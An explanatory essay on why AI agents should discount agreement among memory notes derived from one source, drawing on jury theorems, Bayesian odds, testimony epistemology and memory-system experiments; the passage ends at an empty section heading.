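# How AI agents should discount agreement among notes drawn from the same source

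## How one source turns into several agreeing notes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, such as searching, opening documents and running other software. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, so developers give many agents a memory, which is a store outside the model where the agent writes notes and later retrieves them. These notes may be summaries, extracted facts or conclusions. When the agent has to judge a claim, it may find three notes in favour and none against. Their agreement is a good reason for more confidence if the notes come from three separate documents, but a much weaker reason, and perhaps no reason at all, if they all come from one.

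*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who predict that a firm will default. (In computing, a Sybil is one participant posing as many.) In the first group, one analyst has examined the firm's accounts, another has payment data from its banks and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second, the analysts give different, detailed arguments that all derive from the same credit-rating report. A vote count is the same for both groups, although the second relies on a single report. Statisticians, forecasters and philosophers of testimony worked on this problem long before language models existed, but agents can produce the extra voices with almost no effort, often without anyone intending it.

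### The memory cycle

A language model works only on the text in its context window, the limited stretch of text it processes at one time. Anything the agent learned last month has to be put back into that window before the model can use it. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Learning to Remember*, distinguish memory systems from plain document search, which only has to find passages. A memory system also has to decide what to store, in what form, and when to update or delete it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, list the material for memory as user input, retrieved documents, tool output, feedback, messages from other agents and the agent's own reflections.

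*MEMOIR* (2026) sets out the full cycle of one memory system as an algorithm. When a question arrives, the software scores the stored notes against it and passes the highest-scoring few to the model, which writes an answer. The software then estimates how much each retrieved note contributed, adjusts that note's weight, and adds the new exchange to the store. From time to time it merges clusters of notes and retires notes that newer ones have superseded. Much of the false agreement in agent memories begins with write-back, the step in which an agent stores a new note made from notes it has just retrieved.

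A common search method turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the question in the same way and fetches the notes whose numbers are closest. If one note on a claim is close to the question, its paraphrases usually are too, so the search tends to return a claim together with its restatements.

Some agents open files by name instead of searching by similarity. *Memory tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes one such system. In its worked example, a user asks for help with a customer's ticket, and Claude lists its memory directory, opens a file of customer-service guidelines and offers help based on them. An automatic instruction tells the model to check the directory before anything else and to record its progress as it works, because its context might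 be lost at any moment. The model reads and writes back in the same cycle as an agent that searches by similarity. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. That is a reason to write down more than the current task needs, and some of the extra notes will repeat what is already stored.

### Four routes to agreement without new evidence

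Suppose an AI purchasing agent reads a supplier's newsletter, concludes that the supplier will stop making a certain valve this year, and stores that conclusion as a note. The newsletter is the note's origin, meaning the document or observation from which the note ultimately derives. More notes with the same conclusion can appear in at least four ways, none of which requires a second document that independently confirms the first.

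The agent may open the newsletter again a week later and write another note. This second reading has some value, because the agent may have mixed up two part numbers the first time. Bara had a small language model read short invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue. Each memo gave one business segment's figure outright, another as a percentage of it and another as growth over an earlier quarter, so the model had to calculate the total. The variance due to misreading was about twice the variance due to the memo's own departure from the truth, leaving plenty for a second reading to correct. But the errors of repeated readings correlated at about 0.72, so the model tended to make similar errors each time, and no number of readings could remove an error in the memo itself.

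Or the agent may retrieve its first note, answer a question from it and store the answer. The new note has different wording and a later date, but it adds no evidence, because nobody has looked at the newsletter again. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply this rule in the test software for *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, which assigns a paraphrase of a retrieved note the same source as that note. In one of their cases, a user wants low-carb frozen vegetables, and notes derived from an old keto-bar recommendation crowd out the correction. Retrieving a claim six times without writing changed nothing, but when the test made the agent write a note back after each retrieval, the weighted share of retrieved notes derived from that claim rose from about 0.39 to 0.93. Li and colleagues point out that the original claim need not have been false. An old recommendation may have been sound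 when the agent made it.

Copies also arise between agents that share a store of notes. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents were stopped from retrieving shared notes. Agents running on one closed model family then put forward 2.2 claims per test configuration, down from 8.3, while the number of false claims stayed at 0.5. Most of the claims those agents had been making came after they read the store. Agents running on Qwen, an open model family, showed no such drop in claims.

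Merging is harder to classify. A merged note combines several notes, possibly from several origins, into one. If the agent also keeps the parent notes, the store gains another agreeing note but no new evidence. If the merged note replaces its parents, the agent can undercount the evidence, because three independent findings now look like one. *MEMOIR* replaces the parents and gives the merged note the highest importance weight in the cluster instead of the sum. Two merged notes can also overlap in part. If one rests on the newsletter and an invoice, and the other on the newsletter and a phone call, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether they share an origin.

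Merging can also change the claim. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) lists the loss of details, time order and conditions as a drawback of denser notes. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give the example of a note that a user moved to Boston because of a new job. The history may support the move and the job without showing that the job caused the move. They audited 400 notes, and between 17 and 21 per cent, depending on the collection, still lacked support after a wider search of the history. A writer can also drop a qualification that the history contained. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) traces part of the damage to agents that pool episodes with no common structure. In some of its tests, agents with a repeatedly rewritten memory ended up doing worse than the same agents with no memory.

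The remaining route is through the model's training. Suppose the model has picked up from its training text the idea that this supplier is winding down its valve business. When it reads a vague newsletter, price list and email, it interprets each one to fit that idea. The three notes have different origins on file but share an unrecorded source in the model's parameters. Bara treats those parameters as separate evidence, and observes that a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct or supplement it from what it learned in training. Some apparent copies therefore carry a little extra information, while some apparently separate notes carry less than they seem to. To prevent this, Bara used invented companies and checked that the model could not estimate a company's revenue from its name alone.

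### What three agreeing notes are worth

A note's reliability, *r*, is the probability that the note is right when taken alone. If 65 of every 100 notes of some kind are right, their reliability is 0.65. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a note is equally likely to be wrong whether the claim is true or false.

Two notes are conditionally independent if, once the truth of the claim is fixed, an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other. Suppose the valve will stay in production, and each note has a 0.35 chance of reporting otherwise. Two conditionally independent notes are both wrong with probability 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12. If one is a copy of the other, both are wrong with probability 0.35. The word "conditionally" is needed because even notes whose errors are unrelated agree more often than chance, about 54.5 per cent of the time in this example,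 since both tend towards the truth.

When notes are conditionally independent, their evidence adds up on the log-odds scale. The odds of a claim with probability *p* are *p*/(1−*p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. By Bayes' rule, each note with reliability *r* multiplies the odds by *r*/(1−*r*), so it adds log(*r*/(1−*r*)) to the log-odds. For a claim that starts at even odds, or log-odds of 0, a note with reliability 0.8 adds log 4, about 1.39. Two such notes add 2.77, which gives odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 0.94.

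Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5 and three agreeing notes each have reliability 0.65. If the notes are conditionally independent, the odds are (0.65/0.35)³, about 6.4, and the posterior probability of the claim given the notes is 0.865. If the notes amount to a single report, the odds are 0.65/0.35, about 1.86, and the posterior is 0.650. When errors coincide only some of the time, as they do with fresh readings, the correct posterior usually falls between these two values.

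An agent that picks the wrong figure is badly calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. If an agent states 0.865 for a thousand claims, each resting on three copies of one note, about 650 of them will be true where good calibration would require 865. The Brier score puts a price on the mismatch. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, and lower is better. A stated 0.865 earns 0.018 if the claim is true and 0.748 if it is false. Averaged over many claims, the example gives these scores:

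| Stated probability | Notes are copies (65% of claims true) | Notes are independent (86.5% true) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.650 | 0.228 | 0.163 |
| 0.865 | 0.274 | 0.117 |

An agent that counts copies as confirmations scores worse than one that ignores its notes and answers 0.5 every time. Discounting too much also worsens the score. In either column, choosing the wrong one of the two lower rows adds about 0.046 to the score.

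### Where the answers part

For three notes from a single document, counting every note gives 0.865, while counting each origin once gives 0.650. Other rules discount the notes by how strongly their errors correlate, or compute the posterior from an explicit model of how each note came about. A cautious agent can also assume the worst dependence consistent with what it knows. The choice among these rules depends heavily on three questions of fact.

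An agent can't tell from the text of its notes alone whether they share a source. Bara proves this for two agreeing reports, each right with probability 0.7. The correct posterior is 0.700 if one copies the other and about 0.845 if they are independent, yet the words can be identical in both cases. The agent needs a provenance record, meaning stored links from each note to the notes and origins behind it. Wang and colleagues propose that every note carry its type of source, time, author, supporting evidence and history of changes, along with the operation that produced it. Deployed systems keep similar records. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. That alone may not be enough, since an agent can open twenty documents in one session. The documents may also be copies, so an agent with a complete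 record of three newspaper articles may have read only one wire story. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9 per cent of them to a near-copy from another outlet, a figure they regard as a lower bound.

Language models may not use the knowledge that notes share a source, even when they have it. A model produces an answer from the notes without multiplying odds, unless something makes it do so. Metales and colleagues tested four models, all either small or at least a generation old, on claims about invented people. Two clearly treated identical reprints as confirmation, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent in following a line stating that the reports were one source.

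It is unclear whether any of these corrections makes an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In the table, a rule that collapses three independent confirmations into one does as much damage as a rule that counts one report three times. A correction therefore helps only if the notes in an agent's store are about as dependent as the rule assumes.

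## Counting every note: jury theorems with and without independence

An agent that counts every agreeing note doesn't need a record of where its notes came from or an estimate of how much they depend on one another. The best argument for counting is a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number *n* of jurors choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each is right with the same probability *r*, which is greater than one half, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*,*k*) *r*ᵏ(1−*r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every number *k* of correct jurors greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* jurors. Condorcet's result is that this sum approaches 1 as the jury grows.

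Three independent notes, each with reliability 0.65, are all right with probability 0.65³, or 0.275, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or 0.444. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.718, against 0.650 for a single note. With five notes, this rises to 0.765. The majority of a very large group can be reliable even if each voter is only slightly better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give the case of 100,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time. The chance that their majority is wrong is about one in eight billion.

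*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists five assumptions behind the theorem: equal competence, better-than-chance competence, independence, exactly two options, and a vote from everyone. Agent memories fit most of them poorly. An agent that reads a document that doesn't mention the valve usually writes no note about the valve, so some jurors never vote. Notes also differ in reliability, which a weighted vote can account for. Shapley and Grofman proved in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* (1984) that, with independent votes and even prior odds, the best rule gives a voter with reliability *r* a weight proportional to log(*r*/(1−*r*)). A note with reliability 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and a note with reliability 0.65 gets 0.62, so one note at 0.9 outvotes three at 0.65.

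These weights are the amounts by which independent notes shift the log-odds of a claim, so the correct way to use independent notes is to count every one with its weight.

Counting can also help when independence fails. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. All three run on the same underlying model, but each receives different examples or context. Their majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three alone. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each classifier's errors were ones the other two did not make, so they could outvote it.

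### A memory that counts

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefMem, a memory system for language-model agents that raises its score for a conclusion each time an observation supports it. In the motivating example, an agent's calls to an online service keep timing out. Most memory systems would store "the service failed", so the agent would avoid the service and never find out that it had only hit a temporary limit. BeliefMem stores both explanations, each with its own score, and shows both to the agent.

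When a new observation supports a stored conclusion, the software combines the old score *p* with the strength of the new evidence, Δ, which the language model assigns. The new score is 1 − (1−*p*)(1−Δ), capped at 0.99. Engineers call this formula a noisy-OR. For three notes at 0.65, it gives 1 − 0.35³, or 0.957. The real system forces the first score into the range from 0.7 to 0.9, so the first 0.65 would become 0.7, the third note would bring the score to 0.963, and a fifth would hit the cap. The formula doesn't account for where an observation came from, so rereading the same newsletter raises the score as much as a letter from the supplier would.

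The result is too high even for independent notes, for which the correct posterior is 0.865. The figure of 0.957 is the probability that at least one of three independent notes is right, which includes cases where one note is right and the other two contradict it. The agent can rule those cases out because its notes agree.

Liao and colleagues' appendix describes the scores as confidence scores for ranking and updating, "not calibrated probabilities". The rule worked well for ranking. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, agents with BeliefMem succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 41 per cent without the merging step. In tests on long conversations, the true conclusion ended up with the highest score in 87.7 per cent of cases. A plain tally of supporting observations failed to identify the true conclusion.

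Errors in the scores matter less for a ranking than for a probability, because a ranking needs only the right order. Copies can still upset that order. A false claim with four copies behind it outranks a true one with a single good note. BeliefMem also cuts a conclusion's score to 0.25 when a new observation supports a rival, so an agent that reopened an outdated newsletter would demote the correction it had stored since. When the agent retrieves a claim, it sees the score but not the appendix's warning.

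### What correlation does to a majority

Political scientists and economists have studied correlated jurors since the 1980s. In papers from 1992 to 1995, Krishna Ladha showed that jurors who share information or other common causes usually cast correlated votes even if they never speak to each other. His 1993 theorem covers voters who are interchangeable, meaning the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes stays the same if the voters swap places. Under certain conditions on how their accuracy varies, a majority of such voters still does at least as well as one of them. Ladha also showed that the gain shrinks as the correlation rises, and *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) applies this result to algorithms that vote after analysing the same data.

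When votes are correlated strongly enough, adding voters can make the majority less reliable. In *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting*, Berg (1996) modeled votes using a version of the binomial distribution with a term for pairwise correlation, and found that under fairly strong dependence an extra voter no longer guarantees a more reliable majority.

Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, proved that the theorem still holds for dependent votes if the covariances between them add up to zero or less and average competence stays far enough above one half. Notes from a shared origin have positive covariances, so this result is of little use to an agent weighing them. Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, considered interchangeable voters, who behave as if chance first fixed a level of accuracy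 for the occasion and each voter then erred independently at that level. The probability that the majority is right approaches one as voters are added if and only if that level is above one half on every occasion.

The majority can still converge on the truth when notes are positively correlated. If notes are right 55 per cent of the time on murky questions and 75 per cent on clear ones, their correctness is correlated, but the majority of a large enough set of notes is still almost always right. The theorem fails when there is a kind of question on which most notes are wrong. Peleg and Zamir's inequality also sets an upper limit on the correlation of (*r*−½)/*r*, where *r* is the notes' reliability. For interchangeable notes with reliability 0.65, the theorem fails if the correlation is about 0.23 or more, whatever produces it.

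When later notes copy an earlier one, much weaker correlation can be enough to make many notes no more accurate than a single note. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes a model by Philip Boland in which each juror has some chance of following an opinion leader instead of their own judgment. In an agent's memory, the leader would be the first note on a subject, and later notes would follow it through write-back. If the first note is wrong, a later note is right only when it is based on its own document and that document was read correctly. With reliability 0.65 and a 25 per cent chance of copying, that happens 0.75 × 0.65, or 48.75 per cent, of the time. The majority among thousands of notes will then match the first note whether it is right or wrong, so its accuracy falls to 0.65. The correctness of any two later notes correlates at only about 0.06 in this example.

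Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark study, put exam-style questions to 15 models. When models failed a question, on average 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong option, which would rarely happen if their errors were independent. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the best single model at 0.905, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked, and an unweighted vote counts the weakest model as much as the strongest. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared error to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. With positive dependence, some error remained however large the committee grew.

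### When every juror has the same evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) comes closest to the case of the agent with three notes from one newsletter. It contrasts two juries. In one, each juror inspects the crime scene from a different angle and finds a separate clue, so a larger jury has more evidence. In the other, all the jurors hear the same evidence, so a misleading clue, such as an innocent person's hair that blew onto the scene, can mislead all of them.

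The usual jury model lets the truth influence each vote directly. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth shapes a shared body of evidence, and the evidence shapes the votes. Jurors' errors are then independent given the evidence, but not given the truth alone. If you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that ten jurors have voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too.

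They also redefine competence as the probability that a juror reads the evidence as an ideal observer would, and assume that this probability exceeds one half for any body of evidence. As the jury grows, its majority becomes certain to match the ideal reading, but its chance of matching the truth approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

Suppose newsletters of a certain kind point to the truth with probability 0.749, and each note reports correctly where its newsletter points with probability 0.801. A note is right if both steps succeed or both fail, which happens with probability 0.749 × 0.801 + 0.251 × 0.199, or 0.65. These are the only two values above one half that give each note a reliability of 0.65 and any two notes a dependence δ of 0.3. For δ = 0.6 the values are 0.688 and 0.899. At δ = 1 the notes are copies, or readings that always err together. The majority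 is right with these probabilities:

| Dependence (δ) | 1 note | 3 notes | 5 notes | Unlimited notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.718 | 0.765 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.650 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.749 |
| 0.6 | 0.650 | 0.677 | 0.685 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |

At δ = 0.6, the second and third notes together add 0.027 to accuracy, and all later notes add another 0.011. An agent that keeps counting past the third note gains almost no accuracy, though its confidence keeps rising. When Bara pooled 16 reports from one origin as if they were independent, the ranges contained the true figure 40 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent when the pooling accounted for where the reports came from.

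The figures for unlimited notes hold only if the dependence arises in the way Dietrich and List describe. If instead all the notes copy one note on 30 per cent of occasions, and each note has its own document on the other 70 per cent, any two notes again correlate at 0.3, and a majority of three is again right with probability 0.698. But with unlimited notes the majority is right with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.895, instead of 0.749. A developer therefore can't predict the accuracy of a majority of many notes from a single correlation figure. In 2010 Serguei Kaniovski analysed how a group's reliability changes with the whole structure of dependence among its voters.

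Besides evidence, Dietrich and Spiekermann note, jurors share theories, habits of interpretation and even the temperature of the room. Their revised independence condition holds fixed "the problem", which they define as the truth together with every common cause of the votes. For an agent, the problem would include the newsletter, its ambiguous wording and whatever the model picked up about the supplier in training. Once all of that is fixed, the remaining errors, such as a misread part number, are plausibly independent.

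Competence becomes harder to defend, however, because most notes will be wrong on a problem with a misleading newsletter. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that easy problems are at least as common as equally hard ones, so that an accuracy of 0.7, for instance, is at least as common as an accuracy of 0.3. Larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which voters are right exactly half the time. If 80 per cent of problems are easy and the rest are hard, even an enormous group is right only 80 per cent of the time.

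Competence on average isn't enough to guarantee even that. In one of their examples, voters are right 99 per cent of the time on half of the problems and 49 per cent of the time on the other half, so a single voter is right 74 per cent of the time. Three voters do about as well, but a thousand are right only about 63 per cent of the time. As the group grows further, its accuracy falls towards 50 per cent because the majority gets nearly every hard problem wrong.

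### Majority accuracy is not the agent's confidence

All these results give the probability, before any votes are seen, that the majority will be right. That helps a developer decide how many notes an agent should collect. But the agent already has the notes, so it needs the probability that the claim is true given those notes.

Three independent notes, each right with probability 0.65, are unanimous about 32 per cent of the time, and their verdict is then right with probability 0.865. The other 68 per cent of the time they split two to one, and the majority is right with probability 0.650, the same as a single note. The theorem's 0.718 is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each case occurs. An agent with three notes should not report 0.718, because it will know whether its notes agree.

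*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a larger case. Fourteen independent advisers, each right with probability 0.7, produce a correct majority with probability 0.938 (if a coin toss settles ties). If they split eight to six, the majority is right with probability 0.845. When the advisers' reliability is known, the posterior depends only on the margin, so an eight-to-six split gives the same posterior as two advisers who agree.

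The prior matters too. In the example with δ = 0.3, the majority of an unlimited number of notes is right with probability 0.749. If the prior odds are even, 0.749 is also the most confidence that any number of agreeing notes from one newsletter can justify. But if the newsletter reports a kind of rumour that is true only one time in five, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 0.749/0.251 gives a posterior probability of 0.43. The rumour is still more likely to be false than true, however many notes repeat it.

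Dietrich and List point out that if a court convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.95, and the ideal reading of the evidence puts it no higher than that, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't justify a conviction. Likewise, if an agent must be 95 per cent sure before it cancels an order, and the source behind its notes doesn't support that much confidence, only evidence from another source can justify cancelling.

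The posterior can also be more accurate than the majority. Suppose the memory in which a quarter of later notes copy the first holds a great many notes. If the claim is true and the first note was right, about 74 per cent of the notes support it. If the claim is false and the first note was wrong, about 51 per cent support it. An agent that knew how its notes had come about could therefore treat a 51 per cent majority as a sign that the claim is false. In principle, it could become almost certain of the truth from the same notes whose majority is right only 65 per cent of the time. This has little practical use, because the agent would need thousands of notes to tell 51 per cent from the 49 per cent expected when the claim is true but the first note was wrong.

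## Counting each origin once

An agent that has a record of where its notes came from can correct for copies with little arithmetic. It groups the notes on a claim by origin, gives each group one vote, and combines the votes as if they were independent. Three agreeing notes from one newsletter then count as one, and the posterior stays at 0.650 however many more the agent takes from it.

The rule matters even more when origins disagree. Suppose a phone call to the supplier produced a fourth note, also with reliability 0.65, that the valve will stay in production. An agent that counts every note has two more notes for the newsletter's claim than against it, and gives the claim a probability of 0.775. An agent that counts each origin once has one origin on each side, so the probability goes back to 0.5.

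Journalists and medical reviewers work in much the same way. Many newsrooms have a two-source rule for sensitive claims. An editor holds the story until a second source confirms it, and someone who only heard the claim from the first source doesn't qualify. The *Cochrane Handbook*, the manual for Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical research, tells reviewers to collect all the reports of a study and treat the study, not the report, as the unit. A trial that appears as a conference abstract, a journal article and a later follow-up counts as one trial because all three describe the same patients. The reviewers still read every report, since each may contain details that the others leave out.

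### Why a copied opinion adds nothing

The argument for giving a copy no weight comes from philosophy. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson faced with disagreeing experts should side with the larger camp. His examples include a guru whose followers adopt all his opinions and a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

Reliability alone doesn't give a second opinion weight. Followers who believe exactly what the guru believes are as reliable as the guru, just as a copied note is right as often as the original, but neither the followers nor the copy adds evidence.

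Goldman shows what does with Bayes' rule. Let *H* be the claim, *X* the event that the first person believes it, and *Y* the event that the second does. Learning both multiplies the odds of *H* by

P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not-*H*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not-*H*).

The first ratio is the weight of the first opinion, and the second is what the second opinion adds once the first is known. A blind follower always agrees with the first person, whether or not the claim is true, so the second ratio is 1/1 and the odds don't change.

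A follower's agreement can add no evidence even if it copies only some claims. If an agent writes back to memory 40 per cent of both the true and the false claims it retrieves, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.4, or 1. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

Agreement adds weight to a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. This can happen if the second believer has a separate source of evidence, as with two eyewitnesses or two experiments, or if they listen to the first believer's reasons, look for objections and find that the objections fail. For the purchasing agent, a note made from the supplier's invoice would be a separate source of evidence, while a note made after rechecking the newsletter for a misreading would be a test of the first note.

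Many stored notes have no recorded origin. Goldman mentions the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that, without evidence to the contrary, we may presume that two people's opinions are conditionally independent, and so count how many people agree. That presumption suits strangers better than an agent's notes, because an agent that routinely writes back what it retrieves already has evidence that its notes are not independent.

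### Followers who would have objected

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. According to Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, the assumption is that a layperson's probabilities stay fixed on learning that somebody follows the first expert. But people choose whom to follow. Someone who can't forecast the weather may still be a good judge of forecasters, so if sensible people trust a forecaster, that is a reason to trust the forecaster more. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the point persuasive for climate science, where researchers who take a result from colleagues are good judges of which colleagues to rely on.

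Alexandra is less convinced when Coady extends the point to rumours. Coady argues that a rumour usually gains credibility as it spreads, because people tend to pass on what they find plausible. Alexandra objects that people with shared false beliefs will find the wrong things plausible. Workplace rumours tend to be accurate, but workers have a stake in the truth and some know the facts. An agent's notes are more like rumours in a group with shared false beliefs, because the same model judges plausibility every time.

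It also matters why the agent repeated the claim. A search by similarity of meaning returns the newsletter note because the note is about valves, not because the newsletter is reliable. If the agent had instead chosen the newsletter by comparing its track record with those of other sources, the choice would be some evidence that the newsletter is reliable.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, rejecting the principle that dependent opinions add nothing, at least among people who are equally well placed to judge. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If he double-checks it, or at least satisfies himself that Beth is good at logic, his agreement adds something. If he copies blindly, he is not Beth's equal as a reasoner, which is enough to explain why his opinion adds nothing. On Lackey's view, neither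 case requires a principle about dependence.

Barnett answers with a case in which nobody reasons badly. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody misapplies. If all of them judge a chicken to be male, our confidence should be 0.9, the same as if only one of them had looked. Their opinions count as one, even if they discovered the method separately and never met, because anyone who knew the first verdict could have predicted the others with certainty.

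This test supports much of what Lackey and Coady argue. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so her answer alone justifies a confidence of 0.83. If Chad copies her blindly, confidence stays at 0.83. If he works independently and is as good as Beth, their agreement raises it to 25/26, or 0.96. Barnett also describes a case where Chad copies but has an even chance of catching any mistake. If he never changes a right answer to a wrong one, he agrees with Beth every time she is right and half the time she is wrong. His agreement then doubles the odds that she is right from 5:1 to 10:1, and confidence rises to 0.91.

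The same test applies to vetting. Chad's copying is evidence that he approved of Beth as a source, but if we already know he approved, we can predict the copying, and it adds nothing more.

A note can be predictable from another note without being derived from it. Developers can set a language model to pick its most probable next word every time. If such a model reads the same newsletter twice with the same instructions, it will usually produce the same note. The second note comes from a fresh reading, but it adds almost nothing because an agent could have predicted it from the first. Barnett also describes a student who adopts the most popular answer among three friends. She may be more reliable than any one of them, but her answer is worthless to somebody who has already seen theirs. A merged note is likewise worthless to an agent that still has the notes it was made from.

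Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that, all else being equal, agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth if they did not simply defer to one another. A doctor giving a second opinion may therefore set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and judge from the symptoms and test results, whatever she believes when she takes everything into account. An agent rereading a source can do the same by opening the newsletter before it retrieves its old note. If the old note is already in the context window, the agent is more likely to repeat the note's mistake.

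### One note per origin in an agent's memory

Li and colleagues tested a version of the rule in software in October 2026. They used 190 questions from four existing sets. Three of the sets test recall over long histories, and the fourth tests combining evidence. For each question, they planted a wrong answer in the memory, taken from another question in the same set. One question was about where a woman called Caroline moved from four years ago. The right answer was Sweden, and the planted one was "abstract art".

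The experiment ran each question in four memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem) with three different histories. In the first, the software only stored the planted answer. In the second, it also retrieved that answer six times. In the third, it wrote a new copy after each of the six retrievals. The software then added the same correction to every memory, ran 30 more searches without writing, and had a language model answer the question.

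The correction worked almost perfectly unless the agent had written copies. With the DeepSeek V4 Flash model, 98.4 per cent of answers were right in the first two histories, and none repeated the planted claim. After write-back, only 64 to 68 per cent were right, depending on the memory system, and 20 to 23 per cent repeated the planted claim. Correcting the original left its six copies in storage, where they competed with the correction for places in the search results. Just after the correction, the copies and their original still made up 0.70 to 0.72 of the weighted results, down from 0.93. Their share stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 over the next 30 searches, although the agent wrote nothing further. To retract a claim, an agent therefore also has to find the notes derived from it.

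The remedy in Li and colleagues works between the search and the answer, and leaves the stored notes alone. It has three stages:

- *Selection.* The software groups the retrieved notes by origin and passes on at most one from each group. It scores them by relevance, confidence and reliability of source, with a penalty for notes that the agent has often written or retrieved.
- *Gating.* If a verified correction contradicts a group, the software keeps the whole group out of the model's context.
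- *Authority.* The software tells the model to prefer verified facts. It then checks the draft answer against them and can replace the draft with a short passage from the verified text.

Across the four memory systems, the full remedy raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 0.825 to 0.920 and Kimi K2.6's from 0.782 to 0.916. These figures average the read-only and write-back histories. DeepSeek was already right 98.4 per cent of the time in the read-only history, so almost all the errors left to fix were in the write-back one.

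Li and colleagues also ran DeepSeek with parts of the remedy:

| Parts in use | Accuracy | Answers repeating the planted claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.106 |
| Selection only | 0.651 | 0.095 |
| Gating only | 0.820 | 0.010 |
| Selection and gating | 0.637 | 0.012 |
| Selection, gating and verified facts | 0.912 | 0.031 |
| All of these and the answer check | 0.920 | 0.028 |

On its own, selecting one note per origin lowered accuracy by 17 points. It barely reduced the share of answers that repeated the planted claim, so most of the new errors must have been of another kind. Li and colleagues suggest that selection can remove useful context. In their published cases, the filler notes don't answer the question, so the useful context was probably the correction.

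Gating nearly eliminated the planted claim but left accuracy unchanged. Adding verified facts raised accuracy by 27.5 points, and the answer check added 0.8. No run used verified facts without selection, so we can't tell whether selection helps once the facts are in place. Three rival methods that ranked notes without grouping them by origin reached 0.855 to 0.861 with DeepSeek, which is better than no remedy but worse than the full one.

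The verified correction was the right answer to the question, taken from the benchmark's answer key, so the headline gain is hard to attribute to counting origins once. The answer check could copy the verified text into the answer, and in two of the four memory systems both models scored 1.000. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the full remedy cut DeepSeek's accuracy from 0.378 to 0.212, because it could remove the old claim but had nothing trustworthy to replace it with.

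The results also depended on whether old notes were already causing errors. The remedy raised accuracy where the model had often repeated outdated answers, from 0.610 to 0.870 on shopping tasks and from 0.585 to 0.850 on medical questions. On travel planning, where the model had never done so, accuracy fell from 0.785 to 0.690. Errors in grouping the notes made little difference. When the labels for which notes belonged together were noisy, the remedy raised accuracy from 0.599 to 0.630, about the same gain as with complete records.

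The experiment should have suited the rule, because every extra note was a pure copy and the benchmark supplied each note's origin. But Li and colleagues applied the rule by hiding notes, which it doesn't require. Cochrane reviewers read every report of a trial and still count one trial. An agent could likewise keep all its notes in view and label those that share an origin, although that works only if the model takes the label into account. The study also scored answers as right or wrong and didn't ask the model for probabilities, so it gives no evidence on whether counting each origin once makes an agent's confidence more accurate.

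### The information in a second reading

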